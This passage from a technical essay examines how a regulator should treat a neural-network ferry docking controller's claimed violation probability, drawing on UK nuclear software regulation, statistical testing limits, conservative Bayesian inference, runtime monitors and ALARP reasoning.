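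This agreement between simulation and reality is little evidence about much rarer events, because a simulator can be right about violations that happen once in 100 runs and still be badly wrong about those that happen once in a million. If the safety rate is a share of trials, 99.2 per cent means that four trials were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of unsafe trials anywhere between about 0.2 and 2 per cent.

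An operator can avoid some of the pessimism by measuring the shift in a summary of each run, such as the speed at which the ferry touches the quay. Hashemi and colleagues explain that such a summary cannot shift by more than the whole runs do. But if the summary records only whether a violation occurred, d is the difference between the real and simulated violation probabilities, which is what the operator was trying to find.

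Some recent work breaks the mismatch into parts that are easier to measure. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, with a stated confidence, how far a noisy system's average next state can be from the one a model predicts. A developer could add this gap to the simulated disturbances and rerun the dockings. Because the bound applies to an average, it would not cover an unusually violent gust.

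*SPiDR* (2025) bounds the distance between simulated and real motion mainly by the spread among many versions of a simulator. This distance measures how far outcomes move, so a ferry that always stops a centimetre beyond its predicted position counts as close to the simulation, even though total variation could be at its maximum. The result is therefore more useful for setting a safety margin in metres than for finding d. The spread also cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share.

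*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares 1,600 generated test scenarios with real operating conditions. It infers the frequencies of those conditions from limited samples and expresses them as intervals. A ferry operator could do the same with records of wind, tide and traffic. The intervals would tend to be widest, relative to the frequencies, for the rare combinations that matter most to a claim of 10⁻⁶.

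Huang and colleagues make their guarantee less dependent on the controller. They fit a model to recorded runs and calibrate only its prediction error, which changes much less than the states themselves when the controller changes. In tests on a linear system with five state variables and a nonlinear one with two, their sets still contained more than 99 per cent of runs on average after they changed the controller and the starting states. Sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

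The method assumes that the distribution of random disturbances stays the same. It needs 59 runs to cover 95 per cent of future runs with 95 per cent confidence, but 6.9 million at the ferry's levels of coverage and confidence. Those runs would have to be real dockings to avoid the problem with the simulator.

### Doubt about the whole argument

A developer can have good reasons for every assumption and still be mistaken about one of them. Suppose the operator is 99 per cent sure that they all hold, and knows nothing about the violation probability if they don't. It must then allow for the possibility that every docking would be a violation, so the bound for one docking is

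0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

ten thousand times the developer's claim.

The assumptions hold or fail for all dockings together, so repeated dockings do not reduce this doubt. If the assumptions failed in the worst way, the commuter would face a 0.02 chance of death at each of 500 dockings and would almost certainly die within the year. The bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 100, the same as the doubt. Another 6.9 million runs of the same simulator would not change this bound.

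Few people would expect a tested ferry to crash at every docking, even if the assumptions were wrong. But if wrong assumptions led to one violation in 1,000 dockings, the doubt would still add 10⁻⁵ to the bound, ten times the claimed probability, and put the commuter's risk slightly above the public limit. In the worst case, with a violation at every docking, the operator would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure of the assumptions for the doubt to add no more than ε. It is hard to imagine what evidence about a harbour simulator could justify such confidence.

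*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) explains why β cannot measure this doubt. A confidence interval measures how precise the evidence is, assuming the structure that generates the outcomes is known. It does not measure whether the evidence is complete and relevant, or whether anyone understands that structure. The article recommends adding a confidence argument to the safety argument, to identify the remaining gaps and justify treating them as too small to cause concern. Some methods combine such doubts into a single number, but the article warns that they depend on subjective inputs. The operator's 1 per cent is one of these inputs, and nobody could derive it from the simulated runs.

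A sound bound has the same weakness because, as Hashemi and colleagues note, it too is valid only for the given model. Huang and colleagues report that engineers often choose the assumed limit on disturbances from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the limit covers every disturbance that occurs. A sound bound for the ferry would remove ε and β, but 1 per cent doubt about the model would still leave a bound of 0.01 per docking. However, the operator could measure the wind speed during each docking to check that it stays within the assumed maximum.

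### How regulators tell assessors to handle uncertainty

HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, by which it means that assessors are unaware of something that matters. To address ignorance, it recommends involving people from many disciplines and opening the analysis to outside criticism. Harbour pilots, for example, might mention drifting logs that the developer never thought to simulate. For doubt about a model, HSE relies on rigorous peer review and openness to alternatives. The ferry's operator could therefore ask a second team to build its own simulator and compare the results.

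HSE also requires assessors to test the assumptions that fill gaps in their knowledge, for instance with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the risk with different assumptions. For the ferry, this gives:

| Assumption | Bound per docking | Bound on commuter's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator matches reality | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Real runs are up to 10 times as likely (ρ = 10) | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
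| Real runs are up to 100 times as likely (ρ = 100) | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total variation of 0.00001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 9,100 |
| Total variation of 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 per cent doubt, with nothing known if the assumptions fail | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) asks for sensitivity studies to find "cliff edges", where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences much worse. The network might dock safely in every simulated wind but fail once in 100 dockings when gusts are slightly stronger than those simulated. If such gusts occurred in one docking in 10,000, they would add 10⁻⁶ to the violation probability, doubling the developer's figure.

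When the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE tells assessors to give more weight to the consequences and, in the extreme case, to assume that the accident will happen. They then construct credible scenarios, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one. The ferry's operator would ask what happens when the network drives the ferry into the quay, and whether everyone would survive if the ferry approached more slowly.

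ONR normally wants dutyholders to err on the side of safety, but warns that overly pessimistic analyses of severe accidents can lead them to conclude wrongly that no further improvement is practicable. For example, if the operator assumed that every violation would drown everyone aboard, the analysis would show no lives saved by better fenders.

ONR also expects a safety case to use independent and diverse arguments, so that it does not rely too heavily on any one. ONR normally continues to scrutinise a broadly acceptable risk if the activity is new, novel or complex. A neural network that docks passenger ferries would probably meet that condition, however low the claimed risk.

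### Whether a doubtful probability belongs in the comparison

Such a number arguably does not belong in the tolerability framework at all. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. On this view, people can measure a probability only if they know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. The ferry's developer knows these for the simulator but not for the harbour. Placing 10⁻⁶ beside a limit based on real industrial deaths makes the two look equally well founded. HSE warns that numerical estimates used alone can mislead people into accepting inadequate safety.

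One reply is that every assessment of a rare disaster relies on doubtful probabilities. ONR acknowledges that rare, high-consequence accidents usually have little history and can be very hard to quantify precisely, yet it applies the framework to them. A rule against doubtful probabilities would exclude the nuclear accidents for which HSE first devised the framework.

This reply justifies using uncertain estimates, but not treating them as precise. A nuclear operator that meets ONR's expectations has independent arguments to rely on if its probability is wrong. The ferry's claim depends mostly on one simulator, and an error in that simulator would affect every run in the sample.

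The operator should therefore present the estimate as a range, and the regulator should check whether the decision is the same across that range. The ferry's range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, with the public limit in between, so the comparison cannot show that the risk is tolerable. The operator has to narrow the range with real-world evidence or add protection that does not depend on the simulator. Because the law requires the operator to justify its precautions, the operator cannot ask the regulator to assume that the risk is at the low end of the range.

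### Watching the assumptions in service

A rule for stopping can limit the harm that the remaining doubt might cause. Suppose the operator withdraws the network after its first violation. If the assumptions are false, there will then be at most one violation instead of a possible year of them. The commuter's extra risk falls from 1 in 100 to at most

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

That is still twice the public limit, and the one violation might drown everyone aboard, so the rule cannot replace evidence gathered before passengers travel.

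Clean dockings without passengers would provide some evidence. After 10,000 of them, Bayes' theorem reduces the bound for the next docking from 0.01 to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, because a network with a high violation rate would probably have committed a violation by then. Most of this reassurance comes from the operator's initial 99 per cent confidence. Without it, the dockings support a bound of only about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation also assumes that the network and the harbour do not change.

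Something must also keep the network within the conditions that the claim covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that older safety cases left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision not to fly in extreme weather. Without a human in charge, the system must not start outside its limits and must respond safely if conditions change during a trip. The paper links a lack of such enforcement to a series of crashes between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles that injured at least 15 people and killed one.

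An alarm for unfamiliar conditions is useful but incomplete, because a controller can remain safe in them. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the runs were very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright. An alarm that went off on every unfamiliar run would have raised many false alerts.

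Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule, and tested it on simulated collisions of racing cars. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens its margin of error after a wrong prediction and narrows it slightly after a right one. Other monitors assume a limit on how far operating conditions shift from training conditions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), for example, measures this shift as total variation and subtracts the assumed limit from the guaranteed probability. Lin and colleagues' monitor needs no such limit. When they measured the total variation in their own tests, it was far above what a rival method allowed, even in runs meant to match the training conditions.

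The guarantee concerns the long-run share of wrong predictions, not the chance of a collision. With a target error of 5 per cent and a typical adjustment of 0.01 after each prediction, this share is certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 9,600 predictions. It could be much higher during one dangerous minute. The monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and of all obstacles, so it would not detect the ferry's faulty position sensor.

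An operator who can measure a change in the environment may be able to update the claim. *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that one observable quantity, such as traffic density, controls how the environment behaves. Its planner measures that quantity during operation, generates artificial data to match and recalculates its safety margins. On the ferry, this might work if the harbour became busier, but not if something changed that nobody was measuring.

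Violations are too rare to be the only warning, so the operator should also compare near misses with the simulator's predictions. Suppose the simulated ferry approaches slightly too fast in one docking out of 1,000. The real ferry, which docks about 10,000 times a year, should then have about ten such approaches in that time. If the simulator were right, the chance of 25 or more in a year would be less than 1 in 10,000, so that many would be strong evidence of an error in the simulator. Near misses that match the predictions would be weaker evidence of its accuracy, because some faults cause violations without causing near misses first.

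Smooth dockings also provide little evidence of how the ferry behaves in difficulty. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* describes a similar problem for networks that keep learning in service, in which a well-stabilised system moves too little to produce informative data.

The operator and regulator should agree on triggers before the network enters service, when neither has an incident to explain away. For the ferry, they might choose these:

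| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Any violation | Withdraw the claim and stop using the network |
| 25 fast approaches in a year, where the simulator predicts ten | Withdraw the claim until engineers explain the difference |
| Prediction errors above the calibrated margin more often than the developer stated | Withdraw the claim and check the sensors and the model of the ferry's motion |
| Wind, current or traffic outside the simulated range | Do not use the network for that docking; record how often this happens |
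| A retrained network, a new sensor or altered thrusters | Treat the old claim as expired and test the new system |
| A rebuilt quay or a new shipping route | Suspend the claim until the developer updates the simulator and repeats the runs |

Withdrawal after one violation is reasonable, even though a true ε of 10⁻⁶ allows one per century. With that ε, the chance of a violation in the first year would be only about 1 per cent. If false assumptions would mean one violation in 1,000 dockings, a violation in that year would be almost certain. An operator that initially put the probability of false assumptions at 1 per cent would therefore have to raise it to about 50 per cent after seeing a violation that year, and would be relying on a claim as likely to be false as true if it kept the network running.

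## How regulators have treated probability claims for software

British nuclear regulators devised the tolerability framework, but they limit the failure probability an operator can claim for a computer. ONR currently accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. The ferry's developer claims one violation in a million dockings for a neural network, which is also software. The operator therefore needs to know why ONR is cautious and how far its reasons apply to docking.

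### Why software failures differ from hardware failures

Simple hardware fails mostly at random, as parts wear or break. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, explains that two such parts seldom fail together unless they share a cause. If a valve fails to close once in 1,000 demands, two valves with no shared cause of failure will both fail about once in a million. Engineers can make a system more reliable by adding copies, until most of the remaining failures come from shared causes such as a flood or a maintenance error.

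Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and a mistake takes effect only when particular inputs make the program run the faulty part. Every copy contains the same mistakes. Running the ferry's network on three computers would protect passengers against a broken processor, but in a gust that the network handles badly, all three would send the same wrong command.

Such failures still have a probability because the program's inputs vary, even though the program is fixed. The failure probability is the chance that an input triggers a fault. It therefore depends on the environment as well as the program, just as ε depends on the operating distribution as well as the network, and a good record at one plant may be weak evidence of reliability at another.

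Regulators doubt the evidence for probability claims about software. There are far too many combinations of inputs to test, and no handbook lists failure rates for undiscovered mistakes. A research report for ONR concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

### Sizewell B

The question became urgent in Britain with Sizewell B, the country's first pressurised water reactor. Its protection system shuts the reactor down if plant measurements go outside safe limits. In 1989 an MP asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for this. The minister Michael Spicer replied that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would cover "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

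The primary system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed. This arrangement protects against a broken sensor or processor, but not against a mistake in the software. The designers first wanted to claim a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, meaning that the system would fail to act in one out of 10,000 emergencies. The safety case eventually relied on a claim of 10⁻³. Showing 10⁻³ with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, compared with about 46,000 for 10⁻⁴.

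A minister told Parliament that HSE's nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed the software, which Westinghouse had supplied, and set up a programme of dynamic testing, in which engineers run the finished system and check its responses. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to run these tests in the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

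The two systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. ONR gives the typical division as

10⁻³ (primary) × 10⁻⁴ (secondary) = 10⁻⁷.

The operator made the more demanding claim for the simple hardware. Its case that the two systems would fail independently relied on the secondary system being simple and free of software.

The secondary system's limited scope also made sense. Suppose one kind of fault happens once a year and another once in 10,000 years. With both systems, the frequent fault leads to an accident once in 10 million years. With the primary system alone, the rare fault leads to an accident just as rarely. A weak claim for the software was therefore enough for faults that seldom required it to act.

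Later designs followed the same pattern. HSE wanted the EPR reactor's designers to show that an added safety system, the NCSS, was sufficiently different from the computer-based ones before it would agree to let one be built in Britain. ONR also lists a demand to justify the revised reliability figures for each system alone and for all of them combined. In a more recent assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, ONR welcomed a hardwired protection system alongside the computer-based one and took it as evidence that such systems are reasonably practicable. A ferry operator who left out a simple device to cut the thrust could expect a similar argument from a regulator.

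### ONR's current limits

By default, ONR limits any computer-based system to a failure probability of about 0.3 per demand, which is almost no credit at all. An operator can claim more by making a two-part case, and the limit then depends on the system's class, which reflects how important its function is to safety. ONR gives these figures, in which the integrity levels are those of the international standard IEC 61508:

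| Class of system | Usual claim | Best claim with a stronger case | Integrity level whose techniques ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 1 |

ONR calls the first part of the case "production excellence". The supplier must show that it followed recognised standards, managed quality properly and had every function tested by people who did not design the system. The second part is independent confidence-building, in which a separate team examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. EDF Energy (2024), which runs most of Britain's nuclear stations, lists code analysis, commissioning tests, records of previous use and black-box testing among the possible measures.

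If the independent team finds many faults, ONR expects the operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the checks. By that standard, if the regulator's testers discovered a dangerous gust, it would cast doubt on all of the network's training, and the developer could not simply add that gust to the training data.

ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on such engineering evidence, with statistics in support. Statistical testing means running the system on randomly chosen demands, with each kind of demand about as frequent as in service. The tests must be independent, and the system must start each one in the same state. ONR asks for about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence. For a best estimate, at 50 per cent confidence, about 7,000 are enough.

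The ferry's claim looks a hundred times too ambitious for these limits, but ONR sets them in two units, failures per demand and dangerous failures per year. The second unit suits a control system that works continuously, and the choice makes an enormous difference to a ferry that docks 10,000 times a year:

| How the operator applies a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Best ε it could claim | Commuter's yearly risk at that ε |
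|---|---|---|
| Per docking | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Per year | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10 million |

The developer's ε of 10⁻⁶ converts to 0.01 violations a year, which ONR would consider even for a class 3 system with a strong case. A yearly rate seems the right measure because the network steers the ferry in normal service, not just in emergencies. But ONR also tells inspectors that statistical testing works only for systems that respond to separate demands, and the developer's evidence is entirely statistical.

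Docking falls between the two types. The network acts continuously, but each docking has a beginning and an end, and the developer can reset the network before each run. A sample of whole dockings therefore comes closer to ONR's conditions than a sample from a controller that never stops. Stating the claim per year would not make it easy to support, either. For a claim of 10⁻² a year, ONR suggests the full range of techniques for level 1 and a selection from level 2, and a network whose failure could drown 50 people might well belong in class 1.

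The 2026 draft of ONR's safety assessment principles leaves these limits unchanged, because they come from the guide for inspectors, which is due for separate review in December 2026. The draft principle on what ONR now calls "programmable safety systems" keeps both parts of the case and contains no number. It omits the sentence in the current principles saying that statistical testing is "highly recommended". ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that it has cut the text heavily and moved detail into supporting guidance, so the omission probably does not reflect a change of policy. ONR intends to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

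ONR also proposes that the reliability claimed for any system should take account of its novelty, and that safety systems should avoid complexity. These ideas are not new, but they count against a large neural network.

### Levels of rigour in place of a measured rate

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives each safety function one of four integrity levels. The level sets a target failure rate for the whole function, and engineers calculate whether the hardware meets it. For software, the level mainly determines which techniques the developer must use, with more demanding ones at higher levels. Developers can use statistical testing as one of these techniques, but a good test result does not replace the others. At the Dungeness B nuclear station, engineers used statistical tests as part of the case that the more critical software in a new data processing and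 control system would fail less than once in 100 demands.

Aviation is stricter about keeping failure probabilities out of software assessment. The billion-to-one target applies to failures of aircraft systems, but the industry's software guidance, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A has 71 objectives, such as tracing every piece of code to a requirement and testing each condition that affects a decision in the program. A developer who meets them cannot claim a failure rate for the software on that basis.

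Nobody has established how much each extra technique in this approach reduces the failure rate. Airliners' good safety record suggests that the whole process works, but the process mostly checks that software meets its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down worked as its designers had specified.

### How far failure-free testing can go

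In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why testing could not fill this gap. They considered a program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

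Waiting for a failure is not the only way to test, but clean tests hardly help. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour with 99 per cent confidence, an engineer would need

ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours, or about 525,000 years,

without a single failure. For 10⁻⁴ per demand, the same formula gives ONR's 46,000 tests. If each took ten minutes on real equipment, they would take about 11 months.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would very rarely fail at once. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs a million times each and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence at such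 low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. ONR still calls the independence of two complex computer systems an open question.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. An assessor who starts with no useful knowledge and then sees a program run for t hours without failing should put the chance that it survives another s hours at about

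t ÷ (t + s).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion. An assessor who is confident of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of feasible length must have been nearly that confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, could raise the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

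Neither paper rules out the ferry's claim of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of docking, which is 6,000 times less demanding than 10⁻⁹. The claim is based on 6.9 million failure-free dockings, or 1.15 million hours, which can be run in a simulator.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Littlewood and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which gives earlier evidence some weight without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate was before the tests, and hardly anyone can justify such detail. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask the assessor for much less, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below some value. They then find the prior distribution consistent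 with this statement that gives the worst result.

Suppose the ferry's assessor has confidence θ that the violation probability is no higher than e, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a larger value p. In the worst case, the network either has a violation probability of exactly e or one just above p, where clean runs are least able to expose it. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

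θ(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a p of 10⁻⁶ and an e of 10⁻⁷, the assessor would need these numbers of runs to reach 99.9 per cent confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁷ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7.7 million |
| 90 per cent | 5.2 million |
| 99 per cent | 2.6 million |

The ordinary sampling formula gives 6.9 million, although its 99.9 per cent describes the procedure rather than an assessor's belief. In this example, good prior evidence reduces the required testing by a little over half at best, and weak prior evidence makes the requirement stricter than the ordinary formula's.

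It also shows that real service can add little confidence to a claim of 10⁻⁶. If the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence and counted only real dockings, a full year without a violation would raise that confidence to 90.1 per cent. The same kind of calculation is more useful for gross errors, as in the earlier example of 10,000 clean dockings without passengers.

### What changes when the software is a neural network

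An assessor of ordinary software can gain prior confidence by tracing each requirement in the specification to the code that implements it. A developer can also specify what a neural network must achieve, but no part of the network corresponds to any one requirement.

Some standard checks also become less informative for learned controllers. ONR expects off-site tests to run every line of code at least once, because an untested line might contain an error. In a typical network, the code is a few routines that multiply and add numbers, and a single docking runs nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, so the developer could report near-complete coverage after one test and have learnt almost nothing about how the network behaves.

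Standards do not yet offer a full replacement. Hume (2024), writing for the UK Atomic Energy Authority in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, extends IEC 61508 to AI. The technical report supplies terminology and points to consider, but no rules for achieving an integrity level.

The University of York's AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, comes closer to "production excellence" for machine learning. Its six stages cover the component's safety role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each contributes an argument and evidence to the safety case. Developers turn the system's safety requirements into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, then verify the model on data they did not use to build it. The test results become evidence in the safety case, but AMLAS sets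 no acceptable failure probability, so the developer has to justify one from the wider system. York designed the method for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it does not cover all the problems of a controller that learned to dock by trial and error.

Neural networks have an advantage in testing. Developers usually train a controller in a simulator, which they can also use for millions of test runs. ONR warns that much of the effort in statistical testing of ordinary systems goes into defining the tests and building the rig, and that it can be hard to decide whether a result is correct. But a docking simulator can simply record whether the ferry hit the quay.

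Ordinary software, like neural networks, can be run many times with little effort. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability by running plant software on simulated hardware, which could allow huge numbers of tests at once. Such methods even weaken Butler and Finelli's objection that testing would take too long. A simulator that ran 100 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors would finish 4.6 billion hours of tests in about five years, but the result would hold only for the simulated system.

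### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

ONR commissioned a study from the consultancy Adelard on whether existing regulation suited machine learning. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) describes large potential safety benefits from uses such as autonomous vehicles for cleaning up old sites, alerts to operators and the automation of simple tasks. The study's route map for regulation sets out a programme of work for ONR, and Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) updates it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) discusses how an operator might deal with the uncertainty AI brings.

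ONR and the Environment Agency also tried a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and industry examine a new technology together before anyone applies for approval. They found "limited established relevant good practice" for judging AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. ONR (2026) has since completed a seven-month sandbox on computer vision and data classification. Both tasks are quite different from controlling heavy machinery, so a developer of a learned controller would find few precedents in them.

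NRC's *Externally Focused* records that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly published a paper on AI principles in September 2024. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, reports that the regulators asked for continuous monitoring, a modular approach, data integrity and clear documentation. These requirements concern how an operator builds and runs a system, not how often it may fail. They resemble ONR's preference for engineering evidence over statistics. A modular design would also make it easier to put a simple safeguard around the network.

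### No credit, capped credit or full credit

A regulator could give the network's failure probability no weight. Bloomfield and Rushby support much of the reasoning for this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that conventional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend that designers minimise their trust in the AI and guard it with simpler systems. If the regulator ignores the probability, an impressive figure from a bad simulator cannot mislead anyone.

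Refusing the network any credit means that the guard, the device that cuts the thrust, has to be more reliable. If the operator had to assume that one docking in ten would go wrong, the guard would face 1,000 demands a year. To keep violations to 0.01 a year, it could fail only once in 100,000 demands, and demonstrating that with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460,000 trials without a failure. Refusing all credit also treats a network with millions of clean runs no better than one with ten.

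Capped credit, ONR's approach, would let the operator divide the claim as Sizewell B did:

10⁻⁴ (network) × 10⁻² (device) = 10⁻⁶ per docking.

At 99 per cent confidence, the network's share needs 46,000 clean simulated dockings, and the device's share needs about 460 clean trials, few enough to carry out on the real ferry. The trials must include the kinds of approach that a failing network would produce. The device protects only against excessive speed, so the operator would need another safeguard against a network that steered slowly into a moored boat.

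Multiplying probabilities again raises the question of independence, which Littlewood and John Rushby partly answered in 2012. They considered a complex system beside one so simple that it might have no design faults. If the complex system fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple one has a design fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most the product, 10⁻⁶. This holds even if a faulty simple system would tend to fail on the same demands as the complex one. The assessor's doubts about the two systems can still be linked, for instance if both estimates rely on the same analysis of the harbour. Random hardware failures need a separate allowance.

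ONR would examine such a combination closely. It warns inspectors about operators who add up small credits from several weak systems. It normally limits the total credit for such systems to about 10⁻¹ unless the operator justifies them to the standard of safety systems. The operator would therefore have to make the full two-part case for both the network and the device.

The cap is a judgement about conventional software, and no one has derived it for neural networks. It may allow too strong a claim if the simulator is poor. But it is practical to test in service. The ferry would make 46,000 real dockings in less than five years, whereas a claim of 10⁻⁶ would take centuries to check.

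Supporters of full credit would reply that a fixed cap discards evidence. Two networks might have very different test results and prior evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference credits each according to its own evidence while making the assessor's doubts explicit. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a method, basing prior confidence on verification and other development work. A regulator who ignores that evidence may also push the operator to spend money on a redundant safeguard when better fenders would save more lives.

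The prior confidence is hard to justify. For the ferry, someone would need grounds, before counting any test, for being 90 or 99 per cent sure that the probability of a violation in the real harbour is below 10⁻⁷. Verifying a small part of the network's behaviour could not provide those grounds, and neither could simulated runs, because relying on them would assume that the simulator represents the harbour accurately. Capped credit is therefore the most defensible choice when the network enters service. ONR accepts that better techniques could justify a figure below 10⁻⁴ in future, and a ferry regulator could also raise the network's credit if real dockings and an independently built simulator both supported the increase.

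## Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable

Even if a regulator gives the network full credit, the commuter's claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is in the tolerable region, where the operator must still show that it has done everything reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, reduces this to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do so?

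The operator begins with relevant good practice, lists further measures, estimates the cost and risk reduction of each, and rejects only those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction. ONR treats disproportion as mainly a matter of reasoned argument, supported by cost-benefit analysis.

### Starting from relevant good practice

Relevant good practice is a standard of risk control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies it properly to a suitable case. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by their likely weight in court. Approved codes of practice come first, then regulators' published guidance, then other written sources such as technical standards, and finally unwritten industry practice. An approved code has a special legal status. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), following its advice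 is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. A defendant who did not follow the code must show that they complied with the law in some other way.

"Good" here means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be less than the best anyone has achieved. HSE warns that even a practice used throughout an industry may not reduce risks as far as the law requires.

If good practice covers all the risks of an activity, the dutyholder can usually follow it without weighing risk against cost, because the people who set the standard have already done so. No such standard exists for neural networks that dock ferries, but crews dock ferries every day, and engineers know how to build conventional controllers for ships. The operator is therefore departing from an established practice, and HSE would want assurance that the risks are no greater than that practice would have achieved.

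HSE normally starts the comparison from the present situation or, for a new installation, from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. For the ferry, either rule makes the starting point a trained crew or a conventional controller. If the operator starts instead from the network without safeguards, every safeguard looks like an addition, even those the ferry already has.

HSE accepts a riskier design if the essence of the business would be impossible without it, but expects such cases to be rare. The ferry's business is carrying passengers, which it can do without a neural network.

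Where one accident could harm many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. The operator therefore can't rely on ε alone, even if nobody disputes the figure.

### Further measures for the ferry

Regulators prefer eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to only controlling it. They also prefer engineered protection to procedures that people must remember to follow. For the ferry, this suggests considering the options in roughly this order.

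**A conventional controller** eliminates the problem of a control rule that nobody can read. It may cope less well with crosswinds, and the operator may count the income lost from cancelled sailings as a cost. The network must then offer a benefit that justifies the additional doubt.

The developer could train a network small enough to verify with sound methods, or put a small network between the large one and the thrusters, as Nath and colleagues did with their motion planner. The small network might dock less smoothly.

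Halving the ferry's approach speed cuts its collision energy to a quarter and its stopping distance to about a quarter. This helps regardless of what caused the bad approach, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

**A runtime monitor with a verified fallback.** The fallback is a simple controller that can only bring the ferry to a stop. At each control cycle, the monitor checks whether the fallback would still have room to do so. Let d be the distance to the quay, v the speed of approach, a the weakest deceleration that the fallback achieves in any permitted wind, t the delay before it takes effect, and m a margin for sensor errors. The network keeps control as long as

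d > v² ÷ 2a + v × t + m.

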